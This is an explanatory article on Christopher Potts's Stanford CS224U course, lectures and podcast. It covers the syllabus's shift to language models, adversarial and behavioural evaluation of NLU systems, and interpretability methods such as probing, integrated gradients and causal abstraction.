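# Christopher Potts's public teaching: the CS224U lectures and podcast

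## The course and the podcast

Christopher Potts is a professor of linguistics at Stanford University, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He is also on the faculty of the Stanford AI Lab and the university's group in natural language processing (NLP), the broad field of getting computers to handle text and speech. Between 2012 and 2023 he taught CS224U, a course on natural language understanding (NLU), the part of AI that aims to get machines to understand what language means. He put lectures online for anyone to watch, and in 2022 and 2023 he hosted a podcast of sixteen long interviews that grew out of the class.

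By the end, language models dominated the course. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text or fill a gap in it. It learns by self-supervision, in which the training procedure hides part of a sentence, compares the model's guess with the hidden part and adjusts the model, so nobody has to label the data by hand. In 2021, a group at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

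To compare models, researchers score them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Several of the benchmarks in the course test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Potts used his stock examples in his 2020 slides, *Introduction and course overview*. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved". "Some turtles walk" contradicts "No turtles move". "Every reptile danced" neither entails nor contradicts "A turtle ate".

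### How the course went public

*Teaching*, the course list on Potts's website, first includes CS224U in winter 2012. Bill MacCartney taught it with Potts until 2021, and their classes included both undergraduates and graduate students. Most assignments ended in a "bake-off", an informal competition in which students entered models of their own design. A creative and well-motivated model earned full credit even if it scored badly.

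The course moved online because of the pandemic. Stanford delayed the spring quarter of 2020 by a week, and according to its *Schedule* for that year, the course began by video on 6 April. Potts kept recordings of the meetings on Canvas, the university's internal course site. The course page had slides, notebooks of runnable code and four short screencasts on one topic. In 2021, he moved all the core content into screencasts linked from the homepage and made class meetings optional, as his *Introduction and course overview* for that year explains. In 2022 the screencasts were on YouTube, according to that year's *Introduction and course overview*, and Stanford's *Schedule* for 2022 links to around fifty of them, many covering a single model or technique.

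In the spring 2023 recordings, by contrast, Potts lectures to a room of students, who interrupt him. Stanford Online, the university's outlet for professional and public courses, released them that August under XCS224U, the code for the professional version of the course that Potts had taught since 2020.

### What changed in the syllabus

From 2020 to 2022 Potts opened the course in much the same way. The first part, "A golden age for NLU", covered voice assistants, search engines that interpret whole questions, and benchmark scores climbing towards the human level. The second, "A peek behind the curtain", covered the technology's failures. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answered the clue "Grasshoppers eat it" with "What is kosher". In 2008 a newspaper accidentally republished a 2002 story about United Airlines going bankrupt. Trading programs reacted in seconds,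 and the airline lost a billion dollars of market value within twelve minutes. Each year Potts concluded that NLU was far from solved.

In 2022 he added a third part, "Underlying challenges", on why models score well yet fail in silly ways. Part of his answer was that benchmarks contain errors, biases, gaps and artifacts, which are accidental patterns that let a model guess correctly without understanding. He also complained that leaderboards rank models on a single scale chosen by researchers, and wanted the people who would use a system to decide how models are ranked. On one slide he asked whether ever larger models were bringing diminishing returns. That doubt had faded by the opening lecture of 2023, which Stanford (2023) published as *Intro & Evolution of Natural Language Understanding*. In it, Potts cited a count of more than 100 tasks on which new abilities had emerged, especially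 in the largest models.

He also told that class he had tried to "overhaul" the course, and the schedules support this. The 2012 syllabus had twelve topics, including WordNet (a hand-built database of relations between words), the grammatical parsing of sentences, and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). Most of these were gone by 2020. But the 2020 course still began with vector-space models, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Students did not reach contextual representations, the lists of numbers that a modern language model computes for a word in its particular sentence, until 11 May. In 2023 they reached them on 5 April, at the second class meeting, and the unit on vector-space models was gone.

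Stanford's *Schedule* for 2023 divides the taught material into five units of three meetings each:

- Sentiment across domains: getting a model to judge whether a text is positive or negative when the text differs in kind from its training data, for instance restaurant reviews after film reviews.
- Retrieval with in-context learning: a search system finds relevant passages, and a language model answers a question with those passages and perhaps a few worked examples in front of it, without any further training.
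- Behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs.
- Analysis methods, which look inside it.
- NLP methods: metrics, experimental design and the assessment of systems in real use.

Retrieval had been one of two options for a single assignment in 2022. Testing and explaining models had grown even more. In 2020 "Model explainability" and "Adversarial testing" shared one date near the end of term, and by 2023 the topics that replaced them had six meetings. The course no longer taught NLI as a separate topic but still used it as material for tests. It also dropped its unit on grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, which is a little odd because Potts had written "Grounding is back" in his 2022 slides.

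The simplest interpretation is that researchers no longer had to build language understanding from separate parts. A pretrained model already had a good deal of grammar and word meaning in it, and the remaining work was to steer it, check it and find out how it worked. I would not rely on the syllabus alone for this, since it also reflects the interests of Potts and his collaborators.

 Three of the seven readings in the analysis unit, for example, are by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, with whom Potts regularly publishes.

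For years, Potts had asked systems which US states border no US states. Chat-80, a hand-programmed system from 1980, could handle an elaborate question about the neighbours of Mediterranean countries, but it replied to this one that it did not understand. Wolfram Alpha, launched in 2009, returned a list of states. OpenAI's Ada model of 2020 answered "no", followed by a lot of rambling text. By 2022, OpenAI's Davinci Instruct Beta answered Alaska and Hawaii. Potts told the Stanford class that the field had followed the same pattern, with little progress for a long time and then rapid progress.

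Potts still showed students that the models could be unreliable. When asked whether professional baseball players may glue small wings onto their caps, one OpenAI model answered that no rule forbids it, and its close successor answered that strict rules do. A student reported that Google's Bard had cited rule 3.06. Nobody in the room knew whether that was right, and Potts remarked that fabricated evidence is worse than none. These examples involved models from early 2023 and don't show how later ones behave.

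### The podcast

The podcast began as part of the course. In 2022 Potts scheduled eight "special events", conversations with prominent researchers that students could attend live, mostly on Zoom. Participation counted for 3% of the grade, and all eight conversations became episodes. He continued after the term ended, and in *Podcast episode: Diyi Yang*, from that August, he welcomed listeners to the CS224U podcast without mentioning a class. Potts says in *Selected talks* that he wanted to give students "a sense for these people and how they think about the field".

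UP.audio lists all sixteen episodes of the *CS224U* podcast, which total almost 23 hours. Potts's show notes link to transcripts on the course site. The episodes are grouped below by main subject, though several guests would fit in more than one group.

| Subject | Guest | Topic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models and systems | Rishi Bommasani | Foundation models | 11 April 2022 |
| | Douwe Kiela | Research at Hugging Face | 18 April 2022 |
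| | Omar Khattab | Neural information retrieval | 25 April 2022 |
| | Richard Socher | Conviction in research | 2 May 2022 |
| | Percy Liang | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | 13 June 2022 |
| | Sasha Rush | NLP research, engineering and education | 4 October 2022 |
| Meaning, data and measurement | Adina Williams | Deep linguistic analysis in NLP | 20 April 2022 |
| | Ellie Pavlick | True language understanding | 9 May 2022 |
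| | Roger Levy | Computational psycholinguistics | 10 June 2022 |
| | Marie-Catherine de Marneffe | Understanding your data | 7 November 2022 |
| | Sam Bowman | Benchmarking and AI alignment | 22 February 2023 |
| Language technology and society | Yulia Tsvetkov | Ethical NLP | 16 May 2022 |
| | Kalika Bali | Technologies for a multilingual world | 23 May 2022 |
| | Maria Antoniak | Cultural analytics | 27 June 2022 |
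| | Diyi Yang | Socially aware language technologies | 1 August 2022 |
| | Amir Goldberg | The impact of AI | 27 January 2023 |

The best interviews include details that researchers had not put in their papers. Potts hosted the first interview, *Podcast episode: Rishi Bommasani* (2022), with Dhara Yu of the teaching team. In it, Bommasani describes Stanford's attempt to build its own GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers planned to warm up by copying the older and much smaller GPT-2, which took six or seven months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, trained without trouble, but at 355 million some training runs collapsed. The researchers eventually learned that the smallest model would also have collapsed if they had trained it for longer.

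One remedy was to do a single step of the calculation at full numerical precision and the rest at half precision. Bommasani knew of no principled explanation for why this worked. He said other groups had found their own tricks but for some reason were not writing them up.

There is some evidence that the course changed what people worked on. Bowman, later a professor at New York University, arrived at Stanford mainly as a phonologist, studying the sound systems of languages. In *Podcast episode: Sam Bowman* (2023), Potts asks whether his "light-bulb moment" about neural networks came during a guest lecture in CS224U, and Bowman agrees that the lecture was a big part of his switch to NLP. The lecturer was Richard Socher, whose early neural-network results had already caught Bowman's attention. Bowman went on to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, with about 500,000 sentence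 pairs. His account is limited as evidence, though, because Potts suggested the answer and had been one of his doctoral advisers.

### The webinars, and the course since 2023

Potts also gave standalone talks for the professional course. He has described the first, a 2020 talk on adversarial testing, as "sort of a promotional event", and the later ones may have been partly promotional too.

On 18 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Potts gave a talk on GPT-3 and what might follow it. According to the announcement on cur.at, the talk would cover the building blocks of the new systems and how to assess and understand them reliably. According to a viewer's outline, *GPT-3 and Beyond*, Potts credited the progress to self-supervised training on enormous datasets and showed a chart, which he also used in class, of models' benchmark scores overtaking human scores. Luohan Academy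 published a follow-up interview, *Chris Potts*, under a headline that described models as moving "toward true understanding" with large gaps still to close.

The webinar of 20 November 2024 took its thesis as its title, "Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future of AI". A compound system joins several components, such as a language model, a search engine and a program that checks the output. Potts had already co-written an essay on this with ten others, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), which argued that the best results increasingly came from compound systems, and that the intense focus on models in 2023 was changing quickly as more developers built with them. According to an automatic summary of the talk, Recall's *Large Language Models Get the Hype* (2024), Potts traced the focus on models to the GPT-3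 paper and the race for size that followed, up to Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters.

Potts had a stake in the argument, as a co-author of DSPy, a tool for building pipelines out of language model calls. The thesis is also hard to disprove. In August 2025, according to the list of posts in Potts's *Curios*, he published one that classed GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Genie 3 as compound systems rather than mere models. If the flagship models count as compound systems, almost any progress in AI confirms the prediction. The practical advice to design and test the whole system is still useful.

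On 16 July 2025, Potts joined Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI and the host Aditya Challapally for a Stanford Online webinar. Stanford's *Making GenAI Useful* lists the topics as refining foundation models after training, new options for developers, and what separates successful applications from the rest. The description covers the session as a whole, so readers can't tell from it what Potts himself argued.

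Potts last lists CS224U in spring 2023. The course is absent from his teaching for 2023–24 and 2024–25, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), dated 8 November, shows no later run. The professional version continued until autumn 2024. There is no record for the period after that, and in July 2026 the course homepage still showed the spring 2023 schedule. Potts has kept teaching in public through regular blog posts and podcast appearances up to September 2026.

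## Testing language understanding

Potts began the behavioural evaluation unit of the 2023 course by criticising the usual way of testing models. As he describes it in Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 1* (2023), researchers produce a dataset by a single process, such as scraping a website or paying people to label examples. They train a model on one part, set the other part aside until development is over, and then report the score on that second part as an estimate of how well the system will generalise. Potts considers this very friendly to the system, because the test examples closely resemble the training examples, while what people type into a released product may not. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that this is why systems can do brilliantly on tests and then make obvious mistakes in the real world.

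### SNLI, a benchmark from a single process

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) shows both the uses and the limits of such a dataset. In his interview with Potts, Bowman recalls that the best earlier collection had about a hundred examples, written by experts. Another had about 5,000 training examples, and its creators held a competition to encourage the use of neural networks. As Bowman remembers it, none of the top ten or so entries used one.

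So he collected his own data by showing crowd workers a sentence and asking them to write one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. The technical sense of "contradiction" is hard to explain, so he asked them to treat two sentences as contradictory if they couldn't plausibly both be captions of the same photo. He didn't show the workers any photos, since a photo might have given them information that the model would lack.

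The researchers originally planned to collect 10,000 to 50,000 pairs. Funding from Google let them collect about 500,000, which took eight to ten weeks. Even with that much data, the neural networks at first only roughly tied with a linear model the researchers built, which used every pairing of a word in one sentence with a word in the other. Better neural designs outperformed it within a few months.

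Bowman had doubts about the high scores that followed. Almost all the pairs described everyday scenes, such as children or dogs in a park, and a model could do well by memorising facts about things like frisbees. For the successor, MultiNLI, he and his colleagues took sentences from ten kinds of text and supplied training data for only five. To his surprise, models did about as well on the other five, so changing the genre had not been enough to expose the shortcuts. He still couldn't explain the result in 2023.

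### Challenge tests and adversarial tests

A challenge test poses problems that researchers expect to be hard, given the model's training data. It becomes adversarial when they have studied the model and its data and write examples they know it will get wrong. Potts doesn't distinguish strictly between the two. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, he notes that a test need not be adversarial and might simply check whether a system handles negation. He is firmer that researchers should run the new test only after they have finished developing the system.

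The reading list's first example is Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). It uses SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7 on F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, while people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that systems were matching keywords, so they added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

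A program first alters the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then picks a false answer of the right type and combines it with the altered question to form a statement. Five crowd workers correct the grammar, and three more remove sentences that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the true answer. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean once the paragraph ended with "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

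| Added sentence | Sixteen models (average F1) | People (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging of up to five | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row gives the fairest comparison, because when the attack keeps the worst of several results, people also lose points through ordinary slips unrelated to the added sentence. With one random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost almost 29. A cruder attack, which added ten words of gibberish chosen by trial and error, drove four of the models below 7 on average.

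Potts was just as worried by the change in ranking. In Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Pt 5* (2023), he points out that the top system fell to fifth and the seventh rose to first, and he sees essentially no relationship between the two sets of scores. That is a bit too strong, since the published scores have a correlation of about 0.66, or about 0.4 without the simple baseline that came last on both lists. Still, a SQuAD ranking was a poor guide to which system would do best when distracting text was added.

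Adversarial tests go out of date too. In 2018, Max Glockner and colleagues changed single words in SNLI pairs. In a pair about a girl kneeling in the dirt crying, they changed "very sad" to "very unhappy", and models often treated the new sentence as a contradiction. Accuracy fell by 11 to 36 points for models without a built-in dictionary of word relations. In March 2020, Potts ran the test on RoBERTa, a newer language model that he had simply downloaded. He reports 97% accuracy on 8,193 pairs in his overview slides for the analysis unit.

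Potts calls the test essentially solved, which is fair for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. But RoBERTa scored 0.15 out of 1 on the neutral pairs, which Potts sets aside because there are only 47. These include the kind of example he uses to introduce the test, in which a couple drinking wine might or might not be drinking champagne.

### A failing model or a failing dataset

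A low score on a challenge test may reflect the training data more than the model. In Stanford's *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), Potts compares the model to a person who hears 3, 5, 7 and has to give the next number. The answer is 9 if the list is odd numbers and 11 if it is primes. It would be unfair to scold the person for choosing the wrong one, and researchers make the same mistake when they blame a model for failing to learn something its training data left ambiguous.

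To separate the two cases, he teaches a method by Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith (2019) called inoculation by fine-tuning. The researcher trains the model a little further on a few of the challenge examples and then repeats both tests. If the challenge score rises and the original score holds, the training data had a gap. If the challenge score stays low, the model probably has a weakness. If the original score drops sharply, the challenge examples may be odd in some way.

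Potts's group used the method on negation, which reverses the direction of an inference. "Pizza" implies "food", so "not food" implies "not pizza". The researchers built about 1,500 pairs without negation and a similar number with it. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had been trained on SNLI. It did very well on the pairs without negation but got almost all the negated ones wrong, because it treated them as if the "not" were absent. A little extra training on negated pairs raised the score sharply, with no loss on SNLI, which indicated that the errors came from the rarity of negation in the original training data rather than from a basic limitation of the model.

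The method can't show that a test should always be fair. Potts ends the lecture with a puzzle in which someone sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair. Young children and crows can do this with essentially no training. The task is unfair by Potts's own standard, but a model that fails it may still lack something that people and crows have.

### New combinations of known words

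Many of Potts's worries about models concern systematicity, the way that understanding one sentence brings the ability to understand related ones. In Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 3* (2023), he describes a sentiment model of his own that correctly labeled "They sell a mean apple pie" as positive. It switched to negative when he changed "they" to "she", a change that no English speaker would expect to matter.

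Kim and Linzen created *COGS* (2020) to test this ability on a larger scale. The model converts an English sentence into a logical form, a formal description of its meaning. For "A rose was helped by a dog", the logical form includes a rose, a dog and a helping event, and specifies that the dog helped the rose. *COGS* tests 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences for each. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Kim and Linzen's models scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

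Later systems scored in the 80s overall. As Potts explains in Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 4* (2023), they did very well with familiar words in new positions but scored at or near zero on three kinds of new structure. One used phrases such as "on the plate" to describe subjects, though in training they had described only objects. The other two nested clauses or phrases more deeply than the models had seen. Potts suspected a problem with the test because a whole column of scores was zero.

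Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced the failures to incidental details of the logical forms. Models struggled with deeply nested sentences because of their length. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word, so these long sentences needed numbers that had not appeared in training. The researchers joined existing training sentences together and renumbered them, which supplied the missing numbers without adding deeper nesting. The problem almost disappeared, both for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and for an older type called LSTMs.

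For "on the plate", they added filler words such as "um" and moved some phrases to the front, as in "The box in the tent, Emma was lent". Scores again rose a great deal. This repair is less clean than the one for nesting because it puts a described noun roughly where a subject would go, so the training data now includes some of what the original test withheld.

ReCOGS includes these changes and also assigns variable numbers at random. Potts doesn't think it is necessarily easier than COGS, and parts of it look harder. He admits that a logical form is only another string of symbols, so a test that requires one as output never measures meaning directly.

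### Why passing is no guarantee

Potts demonstrates how little a good score proves with a program that reads a number in words and outputs "even" or "odd". It gets four, twenty-one, thirty-two, thirty-six and sixty-three right. Potts then reveals the code, which is a list of those five numbers with "odd" as the answer to everything else, so it fails on twenty-two. An improved program looks only at the last word and handles twenty-two, but it fails on "sixteen", which isn't on its list. A third program gets sixteen right, but the class never sees how it works.

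Two programs can pass all the same test inputs, however many there are, and one can still fail on the next. A large random sample allows a sound estimate of a program's error rate, but only for inputs of the same kind.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an example from July of how a model can do well in one area and poorly in another. Claude Fable 5 did well on leaderboards for reasoning and coding but solved only 3.5% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the regions in a picture. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and three people averaged 96.1%.

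Percy Liang, who co-authored the SQuAD attack, told Potts in 2022 that years of work on adversarial examples had left him very pessimistic about complete guarantees for large models. Potts replied that people fall for tricks too, and that human-like weaknesses might at least be easier to understand. Liang said that ordinary computers are already far more reliable than people and that AI should have to meet the same standard.

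### The Dynabench dispute

Douwe Kiela led the work on Dynabench, a platform meant to make testing less static, and Potts collaborated on it. People write examples to try to fool a live model, and other people check that the model was wrong. Kiela told Potts that the resulting error rate is more meaningful than accuracy on a fixed test. The examples can also serve as training data, and people then try to fool the improved model.

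Bowman objected to one use of this method, in which researchers publish the examples that fooled one model as a fixed test for others. The first model is bound to do badly because the test is made from its failures. A similar model will probably do badly too, and a very different one may look better than it is. In the Kiela interview, Potts's answer was to keep every example that people write, including those the model got right. Kiela pointed out that his own earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, had not done this. He wanted to give the field a reality check, so its test set contained only examples that had fooled a model, and Bowman's objection still applies to it.

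When Potts raised the subject with Bowman in February 2023, they mostly agreed. Potts argued that developers should "give your system some grief before the world gives you some grief", and Bowman agreed. Bowman also liked counting how many attempts people need to catch a model in a confirmed mistake, but he thought Dynabench gave too much prominence to scores comparing models on the collected examples. Potts would have liked ten models in the loop instead of one.

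### What would count as understanding

In a May 2022 interview, Potts and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University discuss the purpose of these tests in more depth. Potts brings up a pair from her research on NLI: if a picture shows a barbecue, does it follow that it shows a machine? People disagree, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label discards that disagreement. Potts suggests having models predict the whole spread of answers, though he calls this a "bandaid". Pavlick agrees it would be an improvement, but a model could learn the spread without understanding the reasons behind it.

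She thinks the question is unnatural. In conversation, someone might mention standing by the barbecue and then complain about not being able to hear anything over "that machine". Most listeners would adjust their picture of the barbecue and carry on. Potts adds that a person given the original question would want to ask why anyone was asking it. The three fixed labels don't allow either response.

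Earlier in the interview, Potts claims that hardly anyone in the field is a behaviourist, someone who judges understanding by behaviour alone. He argues that researchers must have something internal in mind, because whenever a system passes a test, they decide the test was no good. Pavlick broadly agrees, and thinks researchers avoid saying so because they fear a philosophical argument. But a strict behaviourist could also reject a test for being too narrow, and Jia and Liang answered their doubts about SQuAD with more behavioural testing.

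Potts asks Pavlick whether there is anything more to understanding if a system passes very hard tests and its internal causes and effects match the right model of language or the world. She says no, because she can't see what else to appeal to except some kind of soul, and Potts agrees. Pavlick warns that the internal criterion will be hard to apply, because nobody has a complete causal account of what people do, and researchers will argue about whether a network's version of negation counts as negation.

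Potts tests the idea by asking whether a model trained on detailed digital records of odours could learn to smell without a nose. Pavlick thinks it could. People might object that smelling involves an experience, but she can't verify that experience in other people either. Potts suggests that the experience itself could play a causal role.

Kiela had already done a small version of this. In 2015 he represented smells by their chemical compounds, and the similarities between them matched human associations better than the word-based representations of the time. That is good evidence that a model can learn how smells relate to one another, but it doesn't settle whether the model smells anything. Applying the shared criterion to that question assumes that experience is no more than causal structure, so anyone who disagrees will reject it from the start. The criterion is easier to accept for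 language, where the usual question is whether a system can use and connect meanings correctly.

### Can self-supervision connect words to the world?

In an April 2022 talk, Potts asked whether a purely self-supervised language model could achieve grounded understanding. He told Pavlick that he had "boldly said yes" and was looking for others who would commit publicly.

One of Potts's reasons, which comes up in the Kiela interview, is that people blind from birth can reason accurately about colour words, so understanding a word may not require the matching sense. Kiela replied that blind people still share a world with others through hearing and touch. He thought a learner without any shared perception could never make the first link between a word and a thing.

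Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. They argue that text contains only the language, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn the relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts to impersonate one of them. It gets by in small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

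The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bender and Koller argue about text alone, whereas self-supervision can use any kind of data. Pavlick's group trained a model without any language, only to predict where objects in a simulated 3D space would move next. A small classifier could use the model's internal states to tell some verbs apart, such as "roll" and "slide". "Drop" and "fall" were harder, probably because the model lacked information about holding objects. Potts told Liang that he would rather add video and sensor readings to training than more text. A model trained that way could be grounded even if Bender and Koller are right.

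They do disagree about text-only models, which Potts was at least open to thinking could understand language. The octopus argument is weakest as a prediction about behaviour, because people have written about bears and sticks at length and a model can use those descriptions to give sensible advice. As a claim about what meaning is, the argument depends on accepting its definition of meaning. The leading models of 2026 also learn from images and human feedback, so their successes can't settle whether text alone would have been enough.

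Potts had started out more doubtful about large models. He told Liang in June 2022 that when he first got access to GPT-3, his goal was to break it. Instead it struck him as "a B+ student at doing formal logic", which unsettled him and changed his mind. He had also doubted that size mattered much, but was beginning to think that a massive model might differ in kind from a large one. Liang had been reluctant too, until he saw how many tasks GPT-3 could learn from a prompt. He said BERT alone would never have led him to found a research centre.

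The test was informal, and Potts gave Liang no list of problems or score. It was purely behavioural, whereas the criterion he accepted with Pavlick also requires the right internal structure. By the autumn of 2022 he was arguing with Bowman about how badly language models handled negation.

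## The interpretability lectures of 2023

Potts had agreed with Pavlick that understanding requires the right internal structure as well as the right behaviour. In the five screencasts of the 2023 analysis unit, he taught students how to look for that structure. His main motive was practical. Behavioural tests can't guarantee that a model is free of social bias, for example, and Potts thought such a guarantee would have to come from knowing what causes the model's behaviour.

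In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023), Potts scores three families of methods on whether each one describes a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output), supports causal claims about them, and leads to better models. He gives the scores as emoji, which translate roughly as follows.

| Method | Describes representations | Supports causal claims | Leads to better models |
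|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Feature attribution | Faintly | Yes, for some methods | No clear path |
| Intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intervention, which Potts calls brain surgery, means changing a network's internal values and observing the output. He helped develop several of these methods, and he told students he favours them largely because they do well on the scorecard. But he also chose the criteria, and someone who had spent years on interventions would naturally value what interventions are good at. For instance, the scorecard leaves out how much computation a method needs, which he later names as a serious problem for the early versions of these methods.

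### Probing

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property off another model's internal representations. Suppose they want to know whether BERT encodes parts of speech. They run BERT on a sentence, copy the list of numbers it computes for each word at some layer, and pair each list with the correct label, such as "noun". They then train the probe on perhaps tens of thousands of these pairs, leaving BERT unchanged. If the probe labels new words accurately, they conclude that the layer encodes parts of speech.

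In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues probed BERT this way and found that parts of speech emerged in earlier layers than information about which phrases refer to the same thing. Potts says the result was eye-opening because most people had assumed that BERT's solutions were unsystematic.

In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 2* (2023), Potts warns that the probe might have learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking this with a control task, in which each word gets a fixed random label. A probe can do well on it only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task.

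Potts's 2022 slides included their figures for ELMo, another language model. A probe with its own hidden layer labelled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes labelled parts of speech almost equally well, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about ELMo.

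Potts is more worried about a second difficulty, that a network may contain information it never uses, which selectivity doesn't solve. The same slides include a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One internal unit holds x + y, a second holds x + y + z, and a third holds z. The network outputs the value of the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero.

The network adds all three numbers at once, but probes would find x + y and z with perfect accuracy, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it adds the first two and then the third. Researchers could train a network to store x + y in a chosen unit, but it might still compute its answer without using that unit, so Potts leaves the last mark for probing open.

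### Integrated gradients

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input or network contributed to an output. A basic version multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with small changes in that feature. In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023), Potts tests this method against sensitivity, a rule that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this rule, if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model gives different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

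The basic version breaks the rule even for a network with one input, M(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. M(0) is 0 and M(2) is 1, so the input affects the output. But the method scores an input by multiplying it by the gradient, and that score is zero at both points. At 2 the gradient is zero because the output stops rising once x reaches 1, and at 0 the input itself is zero.

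Integrated gradients, the method Potts teaches, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, often all zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain, i is the feature's index, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

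In practice, software averages over a limited number of points on the path. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, this can take a lot of computation because each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. The scores also depend on the baseline. For text, a row of mask symbols usually works better than a row of padding, according to the slides.

Potts tried the method on a sentiment classifier. In one sentence, "said" got a higher score than "great", which suggested to him that the model had learned how a reporting verb changes the force of a positive word. The guess is reasonable, but the method provides only the scores. When a model makes a mistake, researchers have to choose whether to explain the predicted label or the correct one, and the two can produce quite different scores. Potts sees no general reason to prefer either and advises researchers to state which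 they chose.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction means showing that a network's internal causes and effects match those of a simpler, human-readable model. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small program, match its variables to parts of the network, and test the match with interchange interventions. In each intervention, they replace an internal value the network computed on one input with the value it computed on another, then observe the output.

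Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Pt 4* returns to a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S1 = x + y, copies z into W, and then adds S1 and W. Potts supposes that a part of the network called L3 plays the role of S1 and L1 plays the role of W.

Both the program and the network output 9 for the input 1, 3, 5, and 15 for 4, 5, 6. In the second run, S1 is 4 + 5 = 9. If that 9 replaces S1 in the first run, the program outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then copies L3 from the network's second run into its first. If the network also outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence that L3 plays the role of S1. Swapping W instead gives 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 in the program, so the network should output 10 when the researcher copies L1. If no swap of the remaining part, L2, changes the output, L2 plays no role in the calculation.

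This test catches the mistake that the probes led to. In the network from the 2022 slides, copying the unit that holds x + y leaves the answer at 9, but the hypothesis predicts 14.

Showing that the network's output matches the program's after every possible swap would prove the hypothesis, but even this small network has infinitely many inputs. Researchers instead test a sample of swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share for which the two outputs match. Potts warns that the score depends heavily on which swaps they choose. If a swap shouldn't change the answer, a network can pass by ignoring the swapped part, so the most informative swaps are those that should change the answer.

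*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment on BERT with MQNLI, an artificial NLI benchmark full of words like "every" and "some". The hypothesised program computes the relation between two sentences phrase by phrase. For each of its variables, the researchers took 1,000 examples and tried swaps between pairs of them at many places in BERT. They linked two examples if the swaps worked in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked.

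For almost every variable, the researchers found a sizeable group of examples on which the program matched BERT. The largest group was for the variable representing the object phrase, which matched BERT's fourth layer at the position of the object's adjective. Potts told students that BERT succeeds on MQNLI because it finds compositional solutions, which build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. The experiment only partly supports this claim, because the researchers tested one variable at a time and selected the examples on which the match held.

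### Training a network to match the program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses failed swaps to change the network. Suppose the swap should produce 14 but produces 4. Training treats the difference as an error and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Because the swapped value came from the second run, the correction passes back through both runs. Over many swaps, the network learns to keep x + y in L3. This is why Potts gives interventions the top mark for improving models.

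One experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid. One digit points to the position of the answer. A six, for example, means that the answer is at the lower left. The program identifies the pointer digit and then reads the digit at that position. Potts says IIT achieved state-of-the-art results on this task and on ReaSCAN, which tests whether a model can follow instructions about a simple visual scene. Those results are evidence that the imposed structure helped, but they don't show that ordinary training would have produced it.

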